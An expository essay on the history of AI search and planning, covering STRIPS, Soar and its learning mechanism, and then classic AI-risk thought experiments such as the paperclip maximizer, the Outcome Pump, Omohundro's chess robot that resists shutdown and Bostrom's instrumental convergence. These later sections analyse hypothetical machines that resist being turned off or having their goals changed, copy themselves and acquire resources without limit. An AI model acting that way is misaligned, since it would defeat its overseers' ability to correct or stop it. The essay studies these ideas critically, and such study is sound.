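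Generalising a plan by replacing specific objects with variables could introduce errors. A plan for pushing two boxes to different places could then be applied to the same box twice, and the program would infer that the box was in both places. Fikes and colleagues prevented this by requiring the two boxes to be different.

### A small world

Shakey's world had seven rooms, eight doors and a few large boxes. STRIPS described this world with about 160 axioms. The group painted the objects plain red, grey or white so that the camera could pick out their edges and the range-finder would still get a reflection. In Shakey's model, the robot could meet unknown objects only in the mystery room. Nilsson's collection calls the environment "real, but contrived". Even there the robot was slow. Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, writes that on a very good day it could make and carry out a block-pushing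 plan over a period of hours.

STRIPS made even narrower assumptions, which Fikes and Nilsson listed in 1993. Only one action could happen at a time, every action was instantaneous, and nothing changed unless the robot changed it. The experimenter violated the last assumption by putting a box in the mystery room. PLANEX dealt with the result because STRIPS could not represent another person's actions.

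### The difficulty of planning and the planners of today

Larger worlds are hard for any planner. A model with a hundred facts, each true or false, has about 10^30 possible states. In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that STRIPS-style planning is PSPACE-complete, even in its simplest form, where operators contain no variables. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. "Complete" means that planning is as hard as anything in the class. A fast method for every planning problem would therefore give a fast method for every other problem in PSPACE, including many for which researchers have sought one for decades. Few computer scientists expect such a method to exist. Sometimes the plan is too long to write down. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, and 64 discs need about 18 billion billion.

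Bylander's result is about the worst case. Many practical problems have structure that makes them much easier, and modern planners look for that structure. Most planners still describe actions with STRIPS rules or something derived from them (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017, *Shakey*), though nobody uses the STRIPS program itself. Heuristic search remains the dominant method, according to Gestrin and Seipp (2026, *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*).

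FF, one of the best heuristics, ignores delete lists. If nothing ever becomes false, goals cannot interfere with each other and a plan is easy to find. The length of that plan is the estimate for the real problem. With three discs in the Tower of Hanoi, the estimate is three moves and the true answer is seven. Ignoring delete lists was a flaw in how STRIPS chose its operators, but it is useful in a modern planner, which uses the simplified plan only to decide which state to explore next.

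Planning researchers took years to develop heuristics like FF. Gestrin and Seipp had language models write them instead. In each of 320 rounds, a model rewrote the code of an existing heuristic, and the system tested the result on up to a hundred planning problems and kept the versions that did well. A run cost between about $16 and $33. On eight kinds of problem not used in this process, the best new heuristic solved more tasks than any of the human-written ones. Runs that started from a heuristic with no knowledge did better than those that started from FF, apparently because they explored a wider range of ideas. The finished heuristics are ordinary code, so the planner runs without a language model. It also keeps its guarantees, since a bad heuristic can slow it down but can't make it accept a plan that doesn't reach the goal.

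### Planning as a theory of action

In the late 1980s several researchers argued that planning was the wrong account of how people and animals act. One of them, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that people consult and talk about plans, but that plans do not control what they do from moment to moment. A canoeist, for example, may plan a route down a set of rapids, but once in the water responds to the current with trained skill.

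In the same year, Philip Agre and David Chapman built a program that played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. The program made no plans and reacted to objects it identified by their current role, such as "the bee that is chasing me". In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks went further and argued that a robot could do without a central model because it can look at the world whenever it needs information. His robots had layers of simple behaviours, each linking sensors directly to movement.

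The planners could reply that Shakey had never relied on plans alone. A step such as "go through the door" called a routine that kept checking a list of conditions. The robot drove through if it was in front of an open door, lined itself up if it was only near one, and took a picture if it did not know whether the door was open. In the 1990s Nilsson developed this idea into programs that recheck their conditions continuously while they act. Fikes and Nilsson conceded in 1993 that their framework had been extremely limited, but suggested that early progress may have required severe simplifications.

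They had given a stronger argument for planning in 1971, in reply to colleagues who thought a robot should come with every routine it would ever need. They argued that any such collection is finite, and that a robot that can chain its routines together can also do tasks just outside it. The critics were right about moment-to-moment control, where a detailed plan goes out of date almost at once. But a purely reactive robot can handle only the kinds of situation its designers foresaw, and it cannot work out an eleven-step route to something new. Engineers have largely settled on using both planning and reactive control. Kuipers and colleagues mention a spacecraft and an underwater vehicle whose software has planners in the upper layers and reactive routines below.

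The dispute matters for AI risk because a reactive robot, like the lookup table for the eight-puzzle, can behave purposefully without containing a goal that anyone could read or replace.

### An explicit goal, a complete model and indifference

STRIPS contains such a goal, written as a logical formula. A user could type the task in English, and another program translated it into logic. STRIPS also generates and compares alternatives while it works on the task, and it predicts the result of each action before the robot moves. On four of the five questions, it therefore closely resembles the machines that risk writers later imagined. It differs in the range of candidates it considers, which covers little more than the positions of a robot and some boxes.

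STRIPS treats its lists of an action's effects as complete, whether or not they are. The machines in risk arguments usually have a model that really is complete, or close to it, which makes them far more capable but not more careful.

Suppose a vase stands on the box in the worked example. If the lists for PUSHTHRU don't mention vases, the vase will still be intact in M2, and the plan will look harmless. Now suppose somebody improves the operator so that it correctly predicts that the vase will fall and break. STRIPS will return the same two steps, because the proof that there is a box in R1 doesn't use any fact about the vase. Like the badly worded wishes in stories, the goal leaves out something that people care about.

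An example that Nilsson and Fikes worked out on paper in 1970 shows the program's indifference to what its goal leaves out. The goal was for object B to be at place k and for object C not to be at place c, where it started. The goal did not specify where C should go, so the program left its destination blank. The next step, pushing B, required the robot to be at B's position, b, so the program filled in b as C's destination. The robot then pushed C to b, where B was still standing. The model allowed this because it had no rule against two objects being in the same place, though it did have a rule against one object being in two places.

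## Soar, a general agent built on problem spaces

STRIPS searched for plans, but its programmers had decided in advance how it would choose between branches of the search tree. In 1982 John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began work on Soar, a program that could treat such a choice as a separate problem and search for the answer. Their 1987 paper, *SOAR*, presents the program as the basis for a system that could work on any task, from the routine to the extremely difficult, and learn from all of them. Soar is the most sustained attempt to build a general agent on search, and Laird was still extending it forty years later.

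Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes used for every task. Only the knowledge changes from one task to the next, and a developer building an agent in Soar writes that knowledge as if-then rules.

### Every task as a search

Soar's design rests on the problem space hypothesis, which holds that problem spaces are the fundamental unit of all goal-directed behaviour. The word "all" makes this a difficult claim, because most of what people do with a goal in mind, such as making tea, doesn't feel like a search.

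Laird and colleagues reply that a routine is a search in which the agent already knows the right operator at every step. This is not search in the narrow sense, since the agent never compares options. But the hypothesis implies that an agent that no longer knows which operator to apply partway through a routine should be able to start comparing options in the same problem space, without switching to a separate planning program. With practice, the comparing should become routine again.

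### The decision cycle

Soar has a working memory, which describes the current situation and goal, and a long-term memory of rules. It acts by repeating a short cycle:

1. Every rule whose conditions match the working memory fires, and this continues until no rule has anything to add. Some rules propose operators. Others add preferences, for instance that one operator is better than another or that Soar must reject it.
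2. A fixed procedure reads the preferences. If they settle the matter, Soar selects an operator, and further rules carry it out.
3. If they don't, Soar has reached an impasse, and it automatically sets up a subgoal of resolving it.

*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) attributes impasses to three gaps in knowledge. The rules may propose no operator, propose several without enough information to choose between them, or select one that Soar lacks the knowledge to carry out. The General Problem Solver created a subgoal when it could not apply an operator, while Soar creates one whenever it cannot decide what to do next.

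Inside a subgoal, Soar runs the same cycle, usually in a different problem space, and can reach further impasses. It also keeps checking the higher levels. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, gives the example of a robot deciding which of several blocks to add to a tower when a person takes away all but one. The tie disappears, Soar drops the subgoal, and the robot picks up the remaining block.

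Soar's search method follows from what the agent knows, so nobody has to program one in. An agent that can compare the states its moves lead to, and prefers moves to better states, will move step by step towards higher scores. If it also knows that an opponent makes every second move, it will search the way a chess program does. Laird and colleagues reproduced more than a dozen standard methods this way, including A*.

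### One move before and after learning

Laird and colleagues illustrate the cycle with this eight-puzzle:

```
start      goal
2 8 3      1 2 3
1 6 4      8 _ 4
7 _ 5      7 6 5
```

Tiles 5, 6 and 7 can move. Suppose Soar has rules for making moves and for scoring their results, but none for choosing between moves. The three proposed moves then tie, and this impasse leads Soar to set up a subgoal of choosing one. It has no values by which to compare the moves, so it reaches a second impasse and sets up a second subgoal, in which it makes the move on a copy of the board and scores the result. A move scores 1 if it brings a tile to its proper place, −1 if it takes a tile away from it, and 0 otherwise.

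```
before learning
   which tile: 5, 6 or 7?               tie
      what is moving 6 worth?           no rule
         try it on an imagined board    6 reaches its place:  1
      what is moving 5 worth?           no rule
         try it on an imagined board    5 leaves its place:  -1
      what is moving 7 worth?           no rule
         try it on an imagined board    7 leaves its place:  -1
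   move 6

after learning
   which tile: 5, 6 or 7?               learned rules prefer 6
   move 6
```

The difference comes from chunking, Soar's method of learning. When a subgoal produces a result, Soar traces back through the rules that led to it and finds which facts about the original situation those rules used. These facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. In this case, one of the new rules amounts to "if a move would take a tile into the gap, and the gap is where that tile belongs, the move is worth 1". Nothing in the subgoal depended on the number 6, so the rule does not mention it and applies to every tile.

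A learned rule can be no better than the search that produced it. After tile 6 moves, the gap is in the middle, and moving either tile 8 or tile 1 into it scores 0. Soar picks between them at random, although only moving tile 8 leads to the shortest solution. Chunking also stores the two moves as equally good.

On another eight-puzzle, Soar examined 20 states with learning switched off. With learning on, it examined 15, because rules it learned in the first few moves helped with later ones. When it solved the puzzle again, it examined 10, one for each step of its path. Practice on a puzzle with a different start and goal reduced the 20 states to 16.

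### Preparation and deliberation

In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell described a trade-off between preparation (stored knowledge that a system can retrieve at once) and deliberation (search at the time of the decision). On a graph with preparation on one axis and deliberation on the other, systems of equal ability lie along a curve, with a chess master near the preparation end and a brute-force chess machine near the deliberation end. Preparation is worthwhile when a situation is likely to recur. Deliberation is slower, but it can handle situations that nobody prepared for.

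R1-Soar provides measurements of this trade-off. R1 was an expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as rules, and the Digital Equipment Corporation used it to work out how to fit together the parts of its customers' computers. It had about 3,300 rules. Laird and colleagues describe a partial version in Soar which at first knew only the basic operations, such as putting a module in a slot, and had no advice on when to use them. They then added rules for guiding the search and ran the same order each time:

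| Hand-written guiding rules | Decisions without learning | Decisions while learning | Rules learned | Decisions on a second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,731 | 485 | 59 | 7 |
| 2 | 243 | 111 | 14 | 7 |
| 10 | 150 | 90 | 12 | 7 |

Two rules eliminated 86 per cent of the decisions, cutting a run from about 29 minutes to four. Chunking eliminated even more decisions without a programmer's help, but it needed many more rules because each one was more specific.

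The seven decisions in the last column are less impressive than they look, since Soar was repeating an order it had just completed. A better test used a larger version of R1-Soar and a series of fifteen different orders. Learning reduced the number of decisions by an average of 14 per cent on the first pass, and nearly all of that saving came from repetition within a single order. Little of the learning carried over from one order to the next, and some that did was too general and sent the program down wrong paths. After two rounds of practice on the same fifteen orders, the saving rose to 84 per cent. This version already had 27 guiding rules, which left less to learn, but the results still suggest that chunking helped Soar much more with problems it had already solved than with new ones. Expert iteration, a later training loop for neural networks, also turns the results of search into stored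 skill.

### Learned rules that slowed the program down

Stored knowledge also takes time to use, because on every cycle Soar has to find out which of its rules match the situation. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, measured the effect on eight tasks. After learning, Soar needed five to fourteen times fewer actions on every task. Four tasks ran five to ten times faster as a result. The eight-puzzle took as long as before, and the other three became slower. On the worst, a magic square, Soar took about a sixth as many actions, but each action took 25 times as long, so the run was four times slower.

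The slowdown arises because matching a rule can itself require a search. For example, a learned rule might recognise when a ten-step path connects two points on a grid. If each point has four neighbours, the matching process may have to try 4^10, or about a million, combinations of points. When Soar first looked for the path, it could use a heuristic to head towards the destination. The matching process is fixed and cannot use that heuristic, so learning had replaced a guided search with a blind one. In the worst case the matching problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every example.

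Tambe and colleagues proposed a more restricted language for rules, in which the computation needed to match a rule grows only in proportion to its length. Some facts about a task are harder to express in this language. The problem it was meant to solve was fairly rare, since they found it in only four of the several dozen tasks that people had tried in Soar. The problem shows that moving from deliberation to preparation does not always save work, but it is hardly enough to explain why Soar didn't become a general intelligence.

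### The simulated pilots of 1997

Soar's best-known application was TacAir-Soar, a program that flew aircraft in military simulations. In *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation*, Jones, Laird and Nielsen (1998) report on its use in Synthetic Theater of War 1997, a continuous 48-hour training exercise. TacAir-Soar flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft. Shortly before the exercise, the plan was for it to control more than 200 aircraft at once.

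*Constraints on the Design of a High-Level Model of Cognition* (Jones and Laird, 1997) reports that the program then had more than 4,500 rules and 400 operators. Its developers took this knowledge from military experts and documents, which describe missions and tactics as hierarchies of goals. They tested the program by having experts watch the simulated aircraft and judge whether the manoeuvres, use of weapons and radio messages fitted a plan that a human pilot might follow. The experts' approval is good evidence that the simulated pilots behaved sensibly, but it is weak evidence that they thought like people, because the experts could not see the program's reasoning.

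The simulation also made the pilots' work easier in some respects. The program received altimeter readings as numbers, and radio messages followed templates. Simulated pilots could talk to each other using these, but communication broke down when one had to talk to a person, because real pilots don't keep to the prescribed phrases.

TacAir-Soar seems to have done little searching. A pilot in combat has very little time for each decision, and most of the program's skill lay in rules, prepared by people, that linked a situation to the tactic an expert would use. The most successful agent built on a theory of search therefore relied almost entirely on what Newell called preparation.

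### An agent that stops searching

Unlike the Logic Theorist and STRIPS, Soar can change whether it generates and compares candidates at run time as it gains experience. An agent may compare three moves the first time it encounters a position and go straight to one of them the next time, while its outward behaviour stays the same.

Soar's goal is explicit: working memory holds a description of the desired state, which a user can replace. Learning could remove this flexibility by tying the new rules to the old target. Whether it did so in the eight-puzzle depended on how the programmer described the board. With a plain grid of numbers, Soar needed 112 rules to store a complete set of move sequences for solving the puzzle from any starting position, and those rules worked for only one target. With a description that recorded where each tile was relative to its proper place, it needed only 61,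 and the rules carried over to new targets. A system can therefore stop searching and still be easy to give a new goal.

Soar can predict the results of its actions if someone has supplied rules that simulate them, or if it has learned such rules. It can consider any candidates that the rules for a task describe, from sliding tiles to aircraft manoeuvres. Setting a new goal within a familiar task is easy, but a new kind of task needs a new problem space, which Soar could not construct in 1987.

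Soar's subgoals are also shorter-lived than the ones that worry writers on AI risk. A subgoal exists only to settle a particular decision, and the architecture deletes it when that decision is made or no longer matters. An agent that set up a subgoal of obtaining more computing power would lose that subgoal once the reason for it was gone. But the design would not stop the agent from choosing a harmful action before then.

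### Later versions and the Common Model of Cognition

In 1987, Soar kept all its long-term knowledge in rules and learned only by chunking. Laird and colleagues listed both restrictions among the eleven hypotheses behind the design, but later versions dropped them. Current versions also have a semantic memory for facts and an episodic memory, which saves a snapshot of the agent's situation after every decision. An agent can use old episodes to recall where it last saw an object or to learn what effects its actions tend to have.

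Soar can now learn from rewards as well. Some rules give an operator a number that estimates the reward that will follow from choosing it, and Soar adjusts the number based on what happens. It uses these numbers only when its other preferences leave the decision open. Laird points out that a robot can therefore start with hand-written rules against collisions and learn by trial and error only in the choices that remain. Soar does not use chunking on decisions that depend on these numbers, because chunking requires decisions that would come out the same way every time.

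In 2017 Laird and others described what Soar had in common with two similar architectures, ACT-R and Sigma. Their Common Model of Cognition outlines the memories and processes that a human-like mind might need. It is a sign of agreement among people who build such architectures, although they agreed on less than the problem space hypothesis asserts.

It was earlier called the Standard Model of the Mind. *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (2018) raises the more practical objection that Soar agents have no general knowledge. Laird had acknowledged the problem in 2012, and the paper found no published progress on it since.

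Language models may be able to write some of the rules Soar needs. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses them to generate rules from descriptions in ordinary language, with a water-jug puzzle as its example. Soar could solve such puzzles in the 1980s, but only after a person had written the rules.

### Why trained networks overtook Soar

One explanation is that Soar never had a good source of knowledge. In 1987 Laird and colleagues expected it to eventually acquire knowledge from the outside world, and wrote that until then knowledge was "simply posited". A small amount of the right knowledge could do a lot in R1-Soar, but writing down the knowledge of a single profession for TacAir-Soar took a great deal of work. Language models, including those that now act as agents, acquire their knowledge by training on text.

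Chunking could not fill the gap, because it mostly makes an agent faster at what it can already work out. Soar can search for an answer that its rules imply and then store it, but practice within its own problem spaces can't produce an answer that its rules don't imply. Episodic memory and learning from rewards, which were added later, bring in information from outside, but only from the agent's own experience.

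A second explanation is growing computing power. Keller and Eisenmann, citing the computer scientist Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), note that in language processing, methods that learn from data have tended to overtake expert-designed methods as computers improved. This fits Soar's history, since faster computers do not produce more hand-written rules. But the essay identifies both search and learning as methods that keep improving with more computing power, so its argument counts against hand-written knowledge rather than search.

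The most radical explanation is that search was the wrong model of intelligence. Today's planners are evidence against this, because they still rely on heuristic search. Gestrin and Seipp improved one by having language models write its heuristics. This changed the source of the planner's knowledge but not its method, which again suggests that Soar fell behind mainly because it lacked knowledge. The fluency of language models does make it less plausible that all intelligent behaviour involves comparing alternatives, but it cannot refute the problem space hypothesis, because the hypothesis counts even a routine with only one option at each step as a search.

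## Thought experiments about wishes, paperclips and a chess-playing robot

Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which Newell and Simon later cited as evidence for their hypothesis, had learned to beat Samuel by 1959. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), saw this as a sign that machines could escape their makers' control. Later writers on AI risk imagined machines that act in the whole world instead of on a draughts board.

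### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, describes how such a program plays. It scores each legal move by giving numerical weights to features such as the value and mobility of the pieces, then makes the move with the highest total. From time to time it works out which weights would have best fitted the games it has won and lost. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the draughts program could beat its programmer with tactics nobody had foreseen.

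Wiener then imagines a program of this kind learning to fight a nuclear war. It could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, so it would have to practise on a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the program may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but destroys the country. Wiener compares such machines to the magic that grants wishes literally in folk tales and in "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

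Much of Wiener's warning is about speed. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learned he should have stopped production six months earlier. If people can't interfere with a machine in time, Wiener writes, they "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

Samuel, who worked at IBM, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, arguing that it has no will and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He kept this view in later papers. He called AI neither a myth nor a threat to man in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981) he praised an earlier paper of Wiener's as "level-headed",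 in contrast to the 1960 article.

Samuel was right that the machine has no will, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on it having one. The war program follows its rules for victory exactly, and the harm comes from the rules. Samuel also conceded more than he seems to have noticed when he used the phrase "subsidiary intentions", since later writers argued that one harmless intention can lead to many harmful subsidiary ones.

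### The paperclip maximizer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he warns that well-meaning programmers could make a mistake in such a machine's goal system and leave it with the sole aim of making as many paperclips as possible. It would then turn the Earth, and later growing parts of space, into paperclip factories. In a similar, older scenario by Marvin Minsky, a machine uses up the planet to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

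Bostrom assumes that the machine always evaluates its options by their consequences for its current goals. If it let somebody change its goal, it would later make fewer paperclips, so that option scores badly and the machine resists. A* does not resist when a user gives it a new target pattern, because none of its operators affect the user.

Bostrom also saw an advantage in this, because by the same reasoning a superintelligence that starts with a friendly goal will keep it. He therefore recommended building one with an explicit top goal. In 2003 he was proposing the separate, readable goal of the classical programs partly as a safety measure. He did not claim that every intelligent system has such a goal, and he doubted that people do.

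### The Outcome Pump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full-time on AI risk, published a more mechanical version, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in 2007. It describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If its owner connects it to a coin and asks for heads, the coin comes up heads. The owner can also set a different reset probability for each outcome. If time resets after 99 per cent of heads and 1 per cent of tails, the odds shift from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

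In the story, the device's owner is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his mother is inside. The device doesn't understand English, so he selects her body from a photograph and sets the reset probability to fall as her distance from the centre of the building grows. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

The Outcome Pump is a search in the narrow sense. Ordinary chance generates the candidates, which are whole futures, and the reset probability is the test. There is no heuristic. Every attempt starts again from the same moment, so the device can't concentrate on the futures in which a firefighter has already reached the stairs. Its attempts cost nothing, however, and it can make an enormous number of them. The chance of ending up with a given future is proportional to

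ordinary chance × (1 − reset probability)

The two versions below illustrate this with invented numbers. In the first, a future's chance of surviving the reset is proportional to the mother's distance from the centre. In the second, the chance rises tenfold with every 25 metres.

| Future | Ordinary chance | Distance | Final chance, proportional | Final chance, tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 89.99% | 5 m | 47.3% | 0.01% |
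| A firefighter carries her out | 10% | 50 m | 52.5% | 0.1% |
| The gas main explodes | 0.01% | 200 m | 0.2% | 99.9% |

The explosion is therefore not inevitable. If the device favours distance only mildly, it mostly returns common futures, and rescues are much more common than explosions. Yudkowsky doesn't specify how strongly it favours distance. His other example, a machine that spits out money, uses a mild preference, since an outcome of $100 is ten times as likely to survive as one of $10. The disaster requires both a test that leaves out whether the mother is alive and very strong selection for distance.

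Repairing the test is difficult. If the owner adds a penalty for scattering the building over a wide area, his mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. The device also has a Regret Button, and almost always resets a future in which the owner presses it. But a burning beam kills the owner as he reaches for the button. That future passes the test because the device detects button presses, not regret.

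Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe if it is "smaller than an entire human morality". A human rescuer wouldn't think of blowing up the building, because people don't consider plans they would rate as terrible. In terms of search, a person's values affect both which candidates the generator produces and how the test ranks them, while the Outcome Pump has only the test.

The story is about how much information human values contain, and hence how much a machine would have to care about. In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note that it isn't about an AI and doesn't imply that a superintelligence would misunderstand what people want. Others had applied it to AI more directly. *Value is Complex and Fragile*, a 2012 retelling, recommends the Outcome Pump as a more accurate picture of advanced AI than an efficient butler.

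### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented his paper *The Basic AI Drives* at a conference in March 2008. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argues that even a chess-playing robot will be dangerous unless its designers are very careful. Without such care, he says, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

The argument comes from economics. The expected utility of an action a is the average value of its possible outcomes o, weighted by their probabilities:

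EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

A theorem that goes back to John von Neumann implies that an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it maximized expected utility. Someone with inconsistent preferences, who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, could travel in circles forever and never be better off. Omohundro expects a system that can improve itself to look for such inconsistencies and remove them. It would then become more like an ideal rational agent, whatever its original design.

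Suppose the robot's utility, U, is the number of chess games it wins. If it lets someone turn it off, it wins no more games. If resisting has a one in ten chance of success, and success would bring a thousand more wins, the expected utility of resisting is 100. Resisting is therefore better unless the designers set a penalty of more than 100 for it. More computing power would also help the robot win, as would protecting its utility function, because a later version that didn't value chess wins would win fewer games. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on his website, describes them as instrumental subgoals that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them.

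*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post by the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its designers defined. More computing power can't lead it to tactics that the space doesn't contain. This is correct, and is why a program for the eight-puzzle never pries out the tiles with a knife. But Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes actions in the world, so his robot's space includes the off switch from the start. The post accepts that a program with such a space could find these tactics, but replies that giving it one begs the question. The two sides therefore disagree only about whether chess programs have such a space. Real ones don't, so Omohundro's choice of chess makes his case look weaker than it is.

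### Bostrom's general version

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned these examples into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no restriction on its final goal, because "intelligent search for instrumentally optimal plans and policies" can serve nearly any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals. Bostrom lists five: survival, keeping the same final goals, better reasoning, better technology, and more resources.

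He also qualifies them. A program that can copy itself may not need any particular body to survive, and an agent without efficient technology may find that expansion isn't worth the resources it takes. He disagrees with one of Omohundro's premises. An agent with inconsistent beliefs loses much only if someone exploits them, and correcting them takes effort, so it has no general reason to remove them all. This weakens the argument that self-improving systems will converge on ideal rationality.

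Giving an agent a limited goal may not limit the resources it uses. Suppose a machine's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, and after making them it is 99.9 per cent certain that it has succeeded. Another inspection would raise this to 99.99 per cent. If inspecting carries no penalty and no other action scores higher, a maximizer will inspect the paperclips again, and it could keep acquiring resources for further inspections indefinitely.

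### The five machines as searches

None of these thought experiments describes a search procedure step by step, but each implies that its machine has a source of candidates and a test to apply to them.

| Machine | Goal test | Source of candidates | Space | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War program | Points in a war game | Moves the rules allow | The war game | National survival, time to intervene |
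| Paperclip maximizer | Number of paperclips | Unspecified planning ability | Almost any physical outcome | An upper limit, the value of everything else |
| Outcome Pump | Distance from the building | Chance | Every future that physics allows | Whether the mother lives, how she gets out |
| Chess robot | Games won | Reasoning about the effects of actions | Actions in the world, including changes to itself | Limits on means, harm to others |
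| Bostrom's general agent | Any final goal | Search for the best plan | Anything, including undiscovered physics | A point at which to stop |

All five have a goal that is a separate component, and all compare candidates at run time. The Outcome Pump is the only one without a predictive model, because it tries out each future in reality. Its goal is also easy to change, whereas the paperclip maximizer and the chess robot would try to prevent changes to theirs.

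### Optimization power in bits

In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how much such a machine achieves. Yudkowsky, in *Optimization* (2008), describes planning as "hitting tiny targets in a huge search space". The measure compares the size of the target with the size of the space:

power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

The eight-puzzle has 181,440 reachable boards, and only one is the solved board, so solving it takes log₂ 181,440, or about 17.5, bits. The fifteen-puzzle takes about 43 bits. Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits, and each additional bit halves the size of the target. The Outcome Pump would need about a million attempts on average to produce twenty heads in a row, and twice as many to produce twenty-one.

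The measure depends only on results. A* and the lookup table both score 17.5 bits for solving the eight-puzzle, so a high score doesn't show that a system searches. The measure also requires an observer to know what the system prefers. A person who scrambles the tray at random ends with a board just as rare as the solution, and would score the same 17.5 bits if an observer decided afterwards that this was the intended board. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky answers that an observer should attribute preferences to a system only if doing so helps predict what will happen.

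A commenter on *Optimization* objected that the measure of optimization power ignores effort, so exhaustive search usually counts as the "best" algorithm. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a contributor replied that the measure includes time and memory implicitly, because a system that runs out of either achieves nothing. But this means that time and memory affect the score only when they prevent success. A blind search and A* get the same number of bits for solving an eight-puzzle, although A* examines far fewer states. Yudkowsky therefore defines intelligence separately, as optimization power divided by the resources used. If the resource is the number of states examined, A* with the better heuristic scores about 5,000 times higher than a blind search on puzzles with twelve-move solutions.

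### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had already defined an ideal agent, called AIXI, in 2000. AIXI receives observations and rewards, and it treats every computer program that could have produced them as a possible description of its environment. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ(q), so short descriptions count for more than long ones. AIXI then takes the first action of the plan π that maximizes

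Σ 2^−ℓ(q) × R(q, π)

where R(q, π) is the total reward the plan would earn in environment q up to a fixed time, and the sum covers all programs that agree with its experience so far.

Suppose only two programs remain, of 10 and 13 bits. The first has eight times the weight of the second. Plan A earns a reward of 1 only in the first environment, and plan B earns a reward of 10 only in the second. The weighted totals are in the ratio 8 to 10, so AIXI follows plan B, although the second environment is much less likely.

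AIXI compares every plan in every computable environment. Its definition contains no heuristic and no penalty for computation, side effects, or plans that take control of the source of the rewards. No computer can run it, because no general method can determine which programs will ever finish. Hutter's limited version considers programs of up to l bits, runs each for t steps, and needs roughly t × 2^l steps for every action. If l is only 100, that is about 10^30 × t steps. The weights AIXI gives to environments also depend on the language in which the programs are written. Hibbard (2008) showed that a related measure of intelligence, by Shane Legg and Hutter, is biased unless the choice of language is restricted.

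### Influence and resemblance

Wiener drew on search programs most clearly, since he was writing about real ones. The later authors don't seem to have got the idea from him. A contributor to LessWrong, the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's essays, introduced Wiener's article to other readers in *Norbert Wiener's paper “Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation”* and was surprised by its "strong overlap" with the site's own discussions of AI risk.

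Yudkowsky took at least some of his vocabulary from classical AI. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, another of his 2008 essays, quotes Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum's definition of intelligence as the power to "rapidly find an adequate solution" in what looks like an immense search space. Feigenbaum had been Simon's doctoral student. The definition requires speed and a solution that is merely adequate, and neither condition applies to the Outcome Pump.

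Omohundro's argument instead starts from von Neumann's work on microeconomics, which *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) uses to derive the design that systems converge on. The 2008 talk mentions theorem provers and production systems only in a list of possible designs that also includes neural networks. The underlying theorem concerns which choices an agent makes, not how it makes them, so even a lookup table could satisfy it. The argument brings in planning by adding the condition that the system has some ability to model the future effects of its actions.

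Bostrom falls between the two. He defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning", which sounds like a description of the General Problem Solver. But philosophers discussed means and ends long before computers existed, and his paper draws on David Hume to separate goals from beliefs and on Omohundro for the instrumental goals. The evidence that his argument shares vocabulary and a similar structure with planning programs is stronger than the evidence that it came directly from them.

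### Bounded search and the limit of capability

The machines in these thought experiments differ from the ones Newell and Simon described. They consider far more possibilities than any real program could, and most of them keep looking for something better. Newell and Simon held that symbol systems search because their resources are scarce, and Simon had introduced the word "satisficing" for accepting the first option that is good enough. Wiener had made a similar point about draughts, where considering every reply to every reply is "an impossible task".

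The difference affects which plans a machine finds, because a real planner can examine only a tiny part of a large space and depends on knowledge to suggest candidates. If that knowledge comes from how people rescue each other, the planner will try stairs and ladders and probably never consider a plan that uses the gas main. If it also satisfices, it will stop at the first plan that works. In the same way, a satisficing paperclip machine will stop once it has made 32 paperclips and found that they pass its test. Neither limit makes an incomplete test safe. STRIPS was bounded and kept the first plan it found, but it would still have broken the vase.

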